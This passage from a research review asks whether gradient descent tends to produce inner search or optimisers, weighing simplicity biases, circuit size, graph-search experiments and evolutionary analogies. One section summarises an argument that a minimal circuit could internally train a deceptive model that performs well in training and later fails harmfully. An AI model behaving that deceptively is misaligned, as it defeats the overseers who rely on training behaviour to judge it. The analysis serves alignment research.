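*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* focuses on the computation needed to run a program. Vendrov argues that people associate simplicity with search because of how they write programs. A programmer's time is expensive and computer time is cheap, so programmers aim for short programs. With unlimited computation, the shortest program is usually a search with a simple objective. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

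Gradient descent trains a network whose computation and memory are fixed. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training favors the weights that give the best answers within those limits, and any computation used for search can't be used to run a better stored policy. If evaluating one plan takes ten serial steps and 1% of the network's capacity, the network could evaluate 100 plans at a time for only five rounds, with no capacity left for anything else.

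The size of modern networks makes storing answers even easier. A model with a billion weights has ample room for a list of 10,000 bits, so it gains little by compressing the list. Making a layer wider adds storage but no serial steps.

Vendrov allows for some exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes. These have few regularities for stored rules to exploit, so search takes little computation compared with the alternatives, and training could favor it for its simplicity. This exception may be large, because planning problems are often hard precisely when no shortcut works. The objection also covers only search in Vendrov's narrow sense, so training might still produce a controller that works like a thermostat.

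### Wentworth's answers

Wentworth's case for general-purpose search starts with the claim that training is more likely to find compact solutions because they occupy more of the space of possible weights. A compact solution needs fewer weights, and the rest can take any values without changing the answers. In a network with 100 weights that can each be 0 or 1, a solution that fixes 20 of them leaves 2⁸⁰ settings that work, which is 1,024 times as many as the 2⁷⁰ left by a solution that fixes 30.

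Vendrov answered a similar argument in the comments with a counter-example. If a model just multiplies its input by one square matrix, it generally has no shorter description than the matrix itself. Some matrices are simpler because they discard part of the input, but a random matrix is almost never one of them, so the bias towards short descriptions would be negligible. The example shows that the argument depends on an assumption about how weights map to behaviour, although real networks are not like this model.

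Wentworth also argues that training doesn't have to supply new heuristics for every goal. An efficient search needs heuristics to narrow down where it looks, and a planner can generate them by relaxing constraints, which means ignoring some of them at first. A* gets its straight-line estimate by ignoring the walls of a maze. Someone planning a shopping trip can first pick a time when they're free, and only then consider which shop is nearby. Such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so the same few help with many goals.

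Search also splits problems into smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may pass through Sacramento, so the planner has to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A routine that accepts any start and destination can find both routes, but one with Seattle built in as the destination can't. Wentworth concludes that compactness favours a retargetable routine over one with a fixed goal.

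The argument about heuristics weakens Vendrov's objection considerably, because it shows how a planner could consider only a few candidates. The argument about subproblems is less convincing for a single forward pass. A program can call one routine repeatedly, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and runs once. The network therefore has to store a routine twice to use it in both layer 10 and layer 20, unless it can work on the subproblems in parallel at different tokens.

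### Four measures of simplicity

Researchers use at least four measures of simplicity in this debate, and the measures disagree about the single maze.

| Measure | What it counts | Lower for the single maze |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits in the shortest program | Path-finder |
| Running time | Steps before the program answers | List of turns |
| Circuit size | Logic gates, with every repeated step built separately | List of turns |
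| Weight norm | Overall size of the network's weights | Depends on whether the network can loop |

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't account for how long a program runs. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, so if a program repeats a step a million times, the matching circuit needs about a million copies of that step. Circuit size therefore reflects much of a program's running time.

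Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour inner optimisers and a penalty on running time to work against them. Ordinary training doesn't directly penalise running time, because a forward pass takes equally long whatever the weights are. However, the network can't implement an algorithm that needs more layers than it has.

### What training favours

The clearest evidence on description length comes from small networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function amounts to a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function resulted. They estimated each function's complexity, K, by compressing its list of answers.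 As in earlier work, the probability of getting a particular function had a ceiling that fell exponentially with complexity:

P(function) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

Here a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. The researchers then trained networks on half of the inputs and tested them on the other half, and the networks did well when the target function was simple. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the bias, and the trained networks did worse on simple targets.

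These results support Wentworth's claim that simple behaviour takes up more of the space of weights, but they don't show that training favours short programs with long running times. Compression methods of this kind rely on repetition, so they can't detect that a short program produced a list through a long computation. For example, the correct routes through a million random mazes would look highly irregular, even though one 300-byte program can find them all.

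The measure also depends only on outputs, so minimax and a table that stores the same tic-tac-toe moves count as equally complex. One of the two might still take up more of the weight space, but the experiment can't show this because it groups together all algorithms that compute the same function.

Research on transformers often measures simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone. For three bits, copying the first has a sensitivity of 1, taking the majority has 1.5, and parity (whether the number of ones is odd) has 3. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Peters, Deng and colleagues trained networks on inputs with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean inputs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design with a weaker bias towards simple functions. On majority functions of a few bits, the median of 300 transformers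 beat the best of 300 LSTMs. On randomly chosen functions, the transformers typically failed the clean test, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. Peters and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, saying the transformers settled on the best function for noisy data, which is often less sensitive than the true one.

Problems that call for search often have answers that are sensitive to small changes in the input. Opening one wall can change the whole route through a maze, and moving one pawn can change the best move in chess. A bias towards low sensitivity probably makes training less likely to produce search when smoother rules fit the training data almost as well.

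*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews a finding that better supports the compression argument. Transformers learned the shortest program that fit the data in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. But RASP programs have no open-ended loops, so a short one also finishes quickly. Simplicity bias is not inevitable, since *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks that have specialised activation functions and favour complex functions. The best measure of simplicity is also unsettled, and *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes replacing sensitivity with a test that disturbs all the inputs at once.

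### Small weights, with and without loops

Of the four measures, training acts most directly on weight norm. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every weight a little at each step, and two recent results connect small weights to the other measures.

In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Jacot proves that a weighted sum of the weights' sizes roughly tracks the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function. Minimising this sum guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so a task that needs 1,000 gates could end up with a circuit of about a million. Jacot notes that small circuits do worse than short programs on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length.

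Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a tighter result for looped networks, which can apply the same layers as many times as they need and extend their memory as they go. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, then for large K the smallest norm that computes it is approximately

K / log₂K

in units set by the precision of the weights. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, this gives 2²⁰/20, or roughly 52,000. The logarithm appears because each non-zero weight carries information through its position as well as its value.

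The two results suggest that small weights mean small circuits in a network that runs each layer once, and short programs in a network that can loop. A transformer runs each layer once per forward pass, so pressure for small weights there is closer to pressure for small circuits, and the compression argument is weaker than the maze example suggests. The argument is stronger for looped networks and for models that read back their own text, which Musat counts as another form of looping.

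Both theorems describe the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. Musat also considered very large looped networks with random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost all of these networks never output anything. If it grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. Wentworth's argument about the space of weights therefore doesn't carry over easily to networks where small norms correspond to short programs.

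### Whether the smallest circuit can be an inner optimiser

If training favours small circuits, it might rule out inner optimisers altogether. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a version of this idea in *Open question* (2018). Suppose an inner optimiser predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal. Part of its circuit works out whether to predict well. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts just as well, so the original can't have been the smallest.

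Christiano did not consider this a proof, because the parts of a circuit can be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure would find the smaller version. He also thought the question mattered mainly as a simplified case, since almost all realistic training is also strongly biased towards simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues offered a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimiser.

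Hubinger later argued against Christiano's version in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The construction has four steps.

1. Take a collection of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit for the collection trains a model on the examples and then runs it.
2. Assume that for at least one task, this internal training produces a deceptive model, which performs well in training and later fails in a harmful way.
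3. Join the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, so it also trains models internally and sometimes runs a deceptive one.

The argument works because keeping the outer circuit small does not limit the size of the model it trains, so the smallest circuit for finding a model need not find the smallest model.

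Most of the disagreement is about whether the smallest circuit would learn at all. One commenter expected it to hard-code a good policy for each task, with a few tests to pick the right one. Hubinger answered that hard-coding takes more gates with every added task. If a learning procedure takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 1,000, storing policies takes fewer gates below 1,000 tasks and more above that. Hubinger also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where something like gradient descent is hard to beat. The commenter conceded that learning would beat a lookup table, but still expected direct heuristics to beat learning on structured problems.

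The bowl example makes it plausible that some minimal circuits optimise, which counts against the broad conjecture. Christiano's narrower question remains open, because the construction assumes a deceptive model instead of producing one. Vendrov rejects the premise for a different reason, doubting that search is the most efficient method for the tasks and architectures of modern machine learning.

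### The genome as a narrow channel

Evolution produced brains that plan, but under a pressure for compactness that network training lacks. Natural selection acts on DNA, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. A brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and Musat cites estimates of 4 to 5 bits per synapse. Even at 4 bits, that makes 50 terabytes, more than 60,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Genes therefore can't specify each connection and have to encode rules for growing a brain and for learning from experience.

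Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it may have favoured inner optimisers, since search is a compact way to specify complex behaviour. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such funnel. Vendrov calls the funnel the genomic bottleneck and makes the same point to argue against treating human evolution as a precedent for networks. Training could acquire a bottleneck in future, for example if developers spread it across many computers with slow connections.

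A commenter on Vendrov's post thought the argument overstated the bottleneck's importance, because search is so useful that humans could hardly have succeeded without it. The bottleneck also favours other compact solutions, such as simple learning rules and wiring patterns that repeat across the brain. The bottleneck is a real difference between brains and networks, but it is only a modest reason to expect less search in networks.

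### Arithmetic and Othello from many small rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether training finds compact algorithms, because the column addition taught in schools is a short procedure that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce correct answers.

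Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One of them raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. If a second neuron raised the probability of answers ending in 8, and a third did the same for answers from 140 to 160, only 158, the correct answer, would be raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind, and found that these were the main source of accuracy even early in training. They call the model's method a "bag of heuristics".

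This fits Vendrov's account well. In column addition, each carry depends on the one before it, while heuristics can all run in parallel, which suits a network with few serial steps. But this isn't a direct test of search, because neither method involves comparing options against a goal.

Follow-up studies find more organisation than the word "bag" suggests. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, report that three Llama-3 models share a compact set of neurons across sums written in symbols, in words and in Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

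*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for different digit positions and argues that models combine the groups' results systematically. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence for a "Clock" algorithm, which adds numbers by rotating angles. On a clock with ten hours, for example, 7 plus 5 lands on 2, the last digit of 12. These accounts may be compatible, since *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model.

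Training does produce a compact algorithm in some small networks. Transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, learn a single coherent method that researchers have fully worked out. Weight decay, which favours small weights, can also lead a network to a general solution long after it has memorised its training data, an effect called grokking. It can therefore replace stored answers with a compact method, at least when a few layers are enough to run that method.

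A network trained on the board game Othello relies on heuristics much as the language models do. It learned to predict legal moves from the moves so far, which requires keeping track of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, found that the network works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that if a disc has just landed on a certain square and its neighbours are occupied, those neighbours have changed colour. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. This is evidence against the idea that training reliably finds the shortest program, but the network only had to predict legal moves, not good ones, and that task does not require search.

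## Whether gradient descent can reach a search algorithm

Even if a search algorithm would score best on a task, training may never find it. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it tends to find algorithms that it can build up gradually. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "reachability" for the condition that a path of small weight changes leads to the algorithm, with performance improving at nearly every point. Search could easily fail to meet this condition, because much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. How much that matters depends on how well training gets past points where no small change helps.

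### Half a search algorithm

Suppose a network must choose between four corridors in a maze, only one of which leads to the exit. It can find the right one by tracing the route back from the exit, but each step back needs a working mechanism in its own layer. If the exit is always five steps away, tracing back four steps doesn't identify the corridor, so the network can only guess. Each mechanism helps with some of the mazes if the distance varies.

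| Steps the network can trace back | Accuracy if the exit is always five steps away | Accuracy if it is one to five steps away, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 25% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The same algorithm is the best solution whether the distance is fixed or varies, but gradient descent has an obvious way to reach it only when the distance varies, because training can then add one mechanism at a time. With a fixed distance, the gradient gives no guidance until the whole algorithm exists.

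*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a more formal version of the problem. Suppose a network has to combine several subroutines and gets the right answer only if all of them are right. With ten candidates for each of five subroutines, there are 100,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. If each subroutine had its own feedback, testing every candidate would take 50 trials. Under the paper's assumptions, the time needed to learn from the answer alone grows exponentially with the number of subroutines.

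### Backward chaining in small trees

Training can find a multi-step algorithm of this kind. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million weights on trees of 16 nodes. Each prompt listed the tree's connections in random order, then a goal at the end of one branch, then the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

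The network works backwards from the goal:

1. The first layer copies the upper node of each connection to the position of the lower node, so that a single position holds the whole connection.
2. The first layer also copies the goal to the position where the network is about to write the next node.
3. Each later layer looks up the connection that leads down to the current node and copies its upper node, which moves one level up the tree.

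Six layers allow five moves up the tree. For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once, storing these partial routes at positions, such as commas, that it no longer needs for anything else. It then joins the routes where they overlap. If this isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that favours children which aren't dead ends.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the layer only passes on that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well after the swap. Patching the stored partial routes had little or no effect on these paths but a significant effect on longer ones.

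The training data probably allowed gradient descent to build this algorithm in steps. The trees had routes of different lengths, and the network had to predict every node on a route, so even long routes ended with easy predictions. Each additional layer that climbed a level of the tree would have let the network solve some new cases. This is only a plausible account, because the analysis describes the finished network and not the order in which its parts appeared.

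The result is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. The network is retargetable within its tiny domain, since it accepts any branch end as the goal. But its main method, like Gauss-Jordan elimination, doesn't compare candidates.

### A simpler task that training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that looks even easier. A graph has several arms of equal length that meet at a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Its only real decision is which arm to take, and tracing back from the goal identifies the correct one.

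They trained two transformers, one from scratch and one already trained on text, and a network called Mamba, which has a different design. Each trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks did no better than picking an arm at random, or about 20% accuracy with five arms.

The problem comes from next-token training, in which the network predicts each node from the correct path up to that point. Beyond the first node, every node has only one onward connection, so the network can look up the next node without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, only errors on the first node can push it to learn backward tracing, and it predicts that node correctly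 only if it gets the whole trace right. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if the goal was on another arm.

The task became easy for the same networks when they had to give the path in reverse order, from the goal to the centre. In another variant, the researchers hid the correct path during training and made the network predict all of its nodes at once. This worked only on some of the easier graphs. The network became accurate first on the nodes nearest the goal, then on those further back. Each node it could work out made the one before it easier to find, which is how partial mechanisms are supposed to help gradient descent reach a full search algorithm.

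Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token prediction itself and suspected that it would also fail at harder planning, such as plotting a story. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, largely overturned that conclusion. Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers on 100 million freshly generated examples and confirmed that the original task defeats them, even with only nine nodes. Several small changes then made it learnable with ordinary next-token training:

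- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes on the path
- asking for a path to any node on an arm, instead of always to its end
- mixing graphs of different sizes
- training on trees that branch along the way, then testing on the original graphs

Frydenlund argues that these changes all work by breaking the task into smaller tasks of the same kind. Some of them leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat can't be the whole problem. The success with branching trees may also explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned its task. In their trees, the network often has to choose a branch again further down the route, and these later choices are shorter versions of the first.

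None of Frydenlund's fixes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. It is also unclear whether planning makes the task hard. In one test, the network first had to list each arm's first node next to its last, which requires following every arm but not choosing between them. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concluded that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled connections, and warned against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

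### Larger graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs with many possible routes. The connections are one-way, and no route leads back to where it began. The network has to name only the next node on a path from a start to a goal. It never receives part of the answer, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat. The task is equivalent to finding a proof in a simple logic. For example, a proof might go from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice is warm-blooded" and then to "Alice can shiver".

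The researchers trained tiny six-layer transformers on 883 million examples, using graphs of up to 41 nodes. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right route from the wrong ones. Graphs made by connecting nodes at random rarely need more than one or two steps, and a network trained on them did poorly on deeper problems. A second network was trained on a balanced set, in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics didn't work, and it was almost perfect on all the test sets. A third, trained on look-aheads of up to 12, solved problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

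In the successful networks, each node's position stores the set of nodes that it can reach or that can reach it. If A's set contains D, and D's contains G, the next layer can add G to A's set. A set can therefore double in size with each layer, which would allow up to 64 nodes after six layers. The researchers found this algorithm in the trained networks but not in one with random weights. It is closer to search than backward chaining in a tree is, because it computes where the options lead and selects one that leads to the goal.

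Larger graphs were much harder to learn. With eight-layer networks and 236 million examples, the share of 14 runs that learned the training task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size grew. Using larger networks didn't fix this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a plateau sooner, but their size made no clear difference to how much training they needed to get past it. Training networks to write out the steps of a search made the task easier, but they still had difficulty with larger graphs. All of these networks were small. Saparov and colleagues acknowledged that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy problems, might do better.

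The kind of graph matters as well as its size. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that success varies between kinds of graph even when the network learns the connections from separate training examples instead of reading them in a prompt.

### Training without easy examples

The balanced training set contained problems of every depth, so it offered the kind of path shown in the right-hand column of the maze table. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed that path by returning to graphs with equal arms and training each network on a single depth, and only to name the first node of the correct arm. Each network had to discover the whole strategy at once, with no easier cases or intermediate steps to learn from.

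An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch, discovered strategies up to three steps deep. Adding layers or attention heads did not increase the depth to four. Fine-tuned versions of two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reached five steps. The researchers could not fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it reached seven steps with worked examples in its prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. Larger models were much better at handling many arms but only slightly better at handling long ones.

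The networks first learned to output any neighbour of the central node, which is only as accurate as random guessing. They then either learned the full strategy or stayed at chance accuracy.

Two further results show that training failed to find deeper strategies that similar networks could carry out. Language models trained on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. The small transformer also improved when the researchers first trained it to write out the backward trace and then gradually removed the written steps. On graphs with two arms, it reached six steps this way in a single forward pass.

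These figures use a lenient standard, since a model "reached" a depth if it did measurably better than chance for at least one number of arms. They may be too low for newer models, or for models fine-tuned on more data than the researchers could afford for GPT-4o. But the sudden drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing is what an all-or-nothing loss should produce.

Together with Saparov and colleagues' results, this suggests that whether training reaches a search algorithm depends heavily on the mix of training problems. The data needs easy examples so that the network can learn search in steps, and enough hard ones that solving only the easy ones still leaves a substantial loss. Real tasks often contain both. Chess, for example, has forced wins in one move and in ten. A network trained on chess could therefore learn to look ahead gradually, although heuristics that work in most positions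 would reduce the benefit of doing so. The mix does not explain why networks trained on a balanced set still fail on larger graphs.

### What two layers can express

The gap between what a network can express and what training finds is clearest where mathematicians can prove both. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves both for depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck, backs up to the last node with an untried option, and continues from there. The transformer writes each move as a token and can read all its earlier moves, so the search takes place in text and each forward pass only has to choose the next move.

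They first ask how large a network needs to be. They measure this by representation size, which is the number of attention heads multiplied by the length of each token's list of numbers and by the bits of precision per number. Representation size limits how much information one layer can bring to a single position. It doesn't measure the number of weights or the running time.

A one-layer network needs a representation size of at least order N² for dense graphs with N nodes. The prompt lists each connection as two tokens, its start and its end. In a single layer, the end token doesn't yet carry any information about the start, so the layer can't pick out the connection that leaves the current node. It has to retrieve enough information to recover the end of any connection, and a dense graph has on the order of N² connections.

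A second layer removes the bottleneck, and order N log N is then enough. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 instead of a million. The first layer copies each connection's start to the position of its end. The second has two attention heads:

- The forward head gives a high score to every node that the current one leads to, and cancels the score of any node already visited.
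- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived.

Suppose the high score is 2 and the low score is 1. The start leads to A and B, A is a dead end, and B leads to the goal. At the start, A and B both score 2, and the network picks A. A leads nowhere new, so the start scores highest, with 1, and the network goes back. The forward head now cancels A's score but leaves B's at 2, so the network moves to B and then to the goal.

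This version doesn't use the goal to choose between unvisited nodes, only to decide when to stop. Additional layers can bring the goal into the choice. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k of at least 3, there is a k-layer transformer with a look-ahead of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five layers and 129 for ten. With a look-ahead of 5, the network prefers an unvisited neighbour from which the goal is at most four steps away. If there is none, it continues the ordinary depth-first search. The number grows so fast because each middle layer doubles the distance covered, much like the merging of sets in Saparov and colleagues' networks. The look-ahead only checks whether the goal is within range, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest route or an exponentially faster search.

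The formula gives the number of steps that some network with a given number of layers can look ahead, but training may find a network that manages more or fewer. For eight layers it gives 33 steps, while Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned only 3. For six layers it gives 9, while Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network handled 20. The comparison is rough because the networks' designs differ, but the amount of look-ahead that training found clearly depended on more than the number of layers.

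Training also can't overcome the limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always find the end of a long enough chain in one pass. It can if it writes out the steps.

### What the learning proof assumes

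Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can find the two-layer algorithm. An earlier paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), showed that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees. Graphs with loops and dead ends are harder, because the network has to keep track of where it has been and detect when to turn back.

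The training data is one small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. A central node leads to several dead ends, and the example text visits each in turn, returning to the centre every time. The network learns to predict the next move in this text. During training, the forward score grows about twice as fast as the backtracking score, so the network comes to rank an unvisited node above backtracking whenever there is one.

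The algorithm generalises to every directed graph with the same number of nodes, with an error that shrinks towards zero. In an experiment with 16 nodes, a network trained on a single graph shape eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi still teach the network to search, since every training example demonstrates the correct next move of a depth-first search, including when to turn back. They also fix the first layer in advance, along with what the heads in the second layer copy and where they write it. Training adjusts only how strongly the second layer attends to different tokens, and the symmetry of the data and starting values reduces this to eight numbers. The proof doesn't cover the deeper networks with longer look-ahead, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

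### What learning from answers alone would need

A proof that search emerges by accident would have to assume that every layer starts with random weights and that the model trains only on final answers, not demonstrated steps. It would also have to establish how many easy and hard examples the data needs, and show that training converges to search even when a shortcut fits the data almost as well.

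Ran-Milo and colleagues come closest on the first requirement. They prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach a simple one-layer transformer to write out a chain node by node, if enough examples start near the end of the chain. Without those easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. But a chain has only one route to follow, and the transformer writes down its intermediate steps.

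The experiments have shown more than the proofs have. Saparov and colleagues' networks started from random weights, were given only the next node as an answer, and developed a recognisable search algorithm within a forward pass. But the researchers chose the mix of training problems, balancing it by depth and removing useful heuristics. A stronger test would train a network on data that nobody had arranged to encourage search, then look for the algorithm inside it. To count as general-purpose search, the algorithm would also have to accept other kinds of goals, since the goal in all of these experiments is a node in a graph.

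## How the speed of training compares with evolution

A search algorithm that training can build step by step may still take a long time to appear. Natural selection was even slower, yet it produced brains that learn and plan far faster than genes change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued from this precedent that a slow outer loop makes an inner optimiser likely, because the best thing a slow process can do is produce a faster one. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued that the precedent doesn't apply to training, because evolution was slow in a way that training isn't.

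### Why a slow process might build a faster one

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah claimed that for many tasks gradient descent is "so annoyingly slow and simple and inefficient" that the best way to do the task is to find an inner optimiser. Shah gave the example of searching through programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. The search finds heuristics first and, if it continues for long enough, minimax. Shah also argued that heuristics alone can't make something that replicates well, so evolution had to create humans who could work things out for themselves. This is doubtful, since bacteria replicate extremely well without planning.

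Shah put the chance that advanced AI would be an inner optimiser at "maybe 70%", assuming that AI with general, roughly human abilities would arrive within two decades through techniques close to those of 2019. Shah thought that assumption was 30% to 40% likely to hold. The 70% isn't an estimate for general-purpose search. Shah expected a mishmash of heuristics that nobody could separate into a goal and an ability to pursue goals, just as nobody can separate a person's mind that way. Such a system might learn quickly and still not be retargetable.

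Hubinger and colleagues' budget model gives the argument some support. With 100 instances and a training budget of 10,000 bits, the best policy combined 50 bits of search with 75 bits of tuning for each instance. If slower training cuts the budget to 2,500 bits, building the same 50 bits of search uses all of it and leaves none for tuning. But slower training also builds search more slowly, and a budget of 100 bits is enough to build only 10 bits of search.

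### Billions of updates that mostly disappear

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputed the use of evolution as a precedent for AI development. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that its proponents compare to the sudden rise of human civilisation.

Pope attributes that rise to humans gaining the ability to teach each other, which let some of what they learned outlast them. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. The brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection adjusts the genes once. In most animals, the results of those updates are lost at death. If teaching preserved only one part in 10,000 of them in humans, that would still equal about 120,000 brain updates per generation, so culture could advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

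According to Pope, nothing in ordinary AI training resembles the gap in speed between evolution and learning within a lifetime. To reproduce it, a developer would have to deliberately build an obvious inner optimiser, give it around a billion times as much optimisation as the outer loop, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have deliberately built two-level systems, but one well-known method spent only 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. *A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises Pope's view of training as a single continuous lifetime, because the weights are not repeatedly wiped.

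One commenter doubted the biology, arguing that animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including teaching, hormones and altered surroundings such as beaver dams, so it would be surprising if evolution had left so large a gain unused until humans appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that "no evidence" is too strong. People would have found it reassuring if human abilities had grown smoothly over millions of years, so the jump that did happen must be at least some evidence for concern. Mowshowitz's reasoning is right, although the evidence may be weak.

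Pope's argument is also compatible with much of Shah's. It concerns how much faster an inner process could be than the outer one, and a network could run a search in every forward pass without being a billion times faster than its training. But Pope's argument does undermine the use of human brains as a reason to expect such a search.

### Two ways to match the parts

Shah and Pope also match the parts of the comparison differently.

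| In biology | Shah's comparison | Pope's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers revising the design |
| Learning within a life | Learning inside the running model | Gradient descent |

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, had already argued for the second version in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Byrnes likened the genome to the code that engineers write, and learning within a life to training. Byrnes also suggested why people, rather than automated search, invented the well-known learning algorithms. Automated search is good at producing algorithms that are very complicated but need little computation, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, while learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run. If automated search did find a learning algorithm inside a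 neural network, the algorithm would have to be built from the network's fixed operations, mostly matrix multiplication, and Byrnes expected it to run many times slower than the same algorithm in ordinary code.

Biology partly fits this picture. Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He acknowledged that another school of thought, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. The genome is far too small to specify a brain's connections, which favours Byrnes's view.

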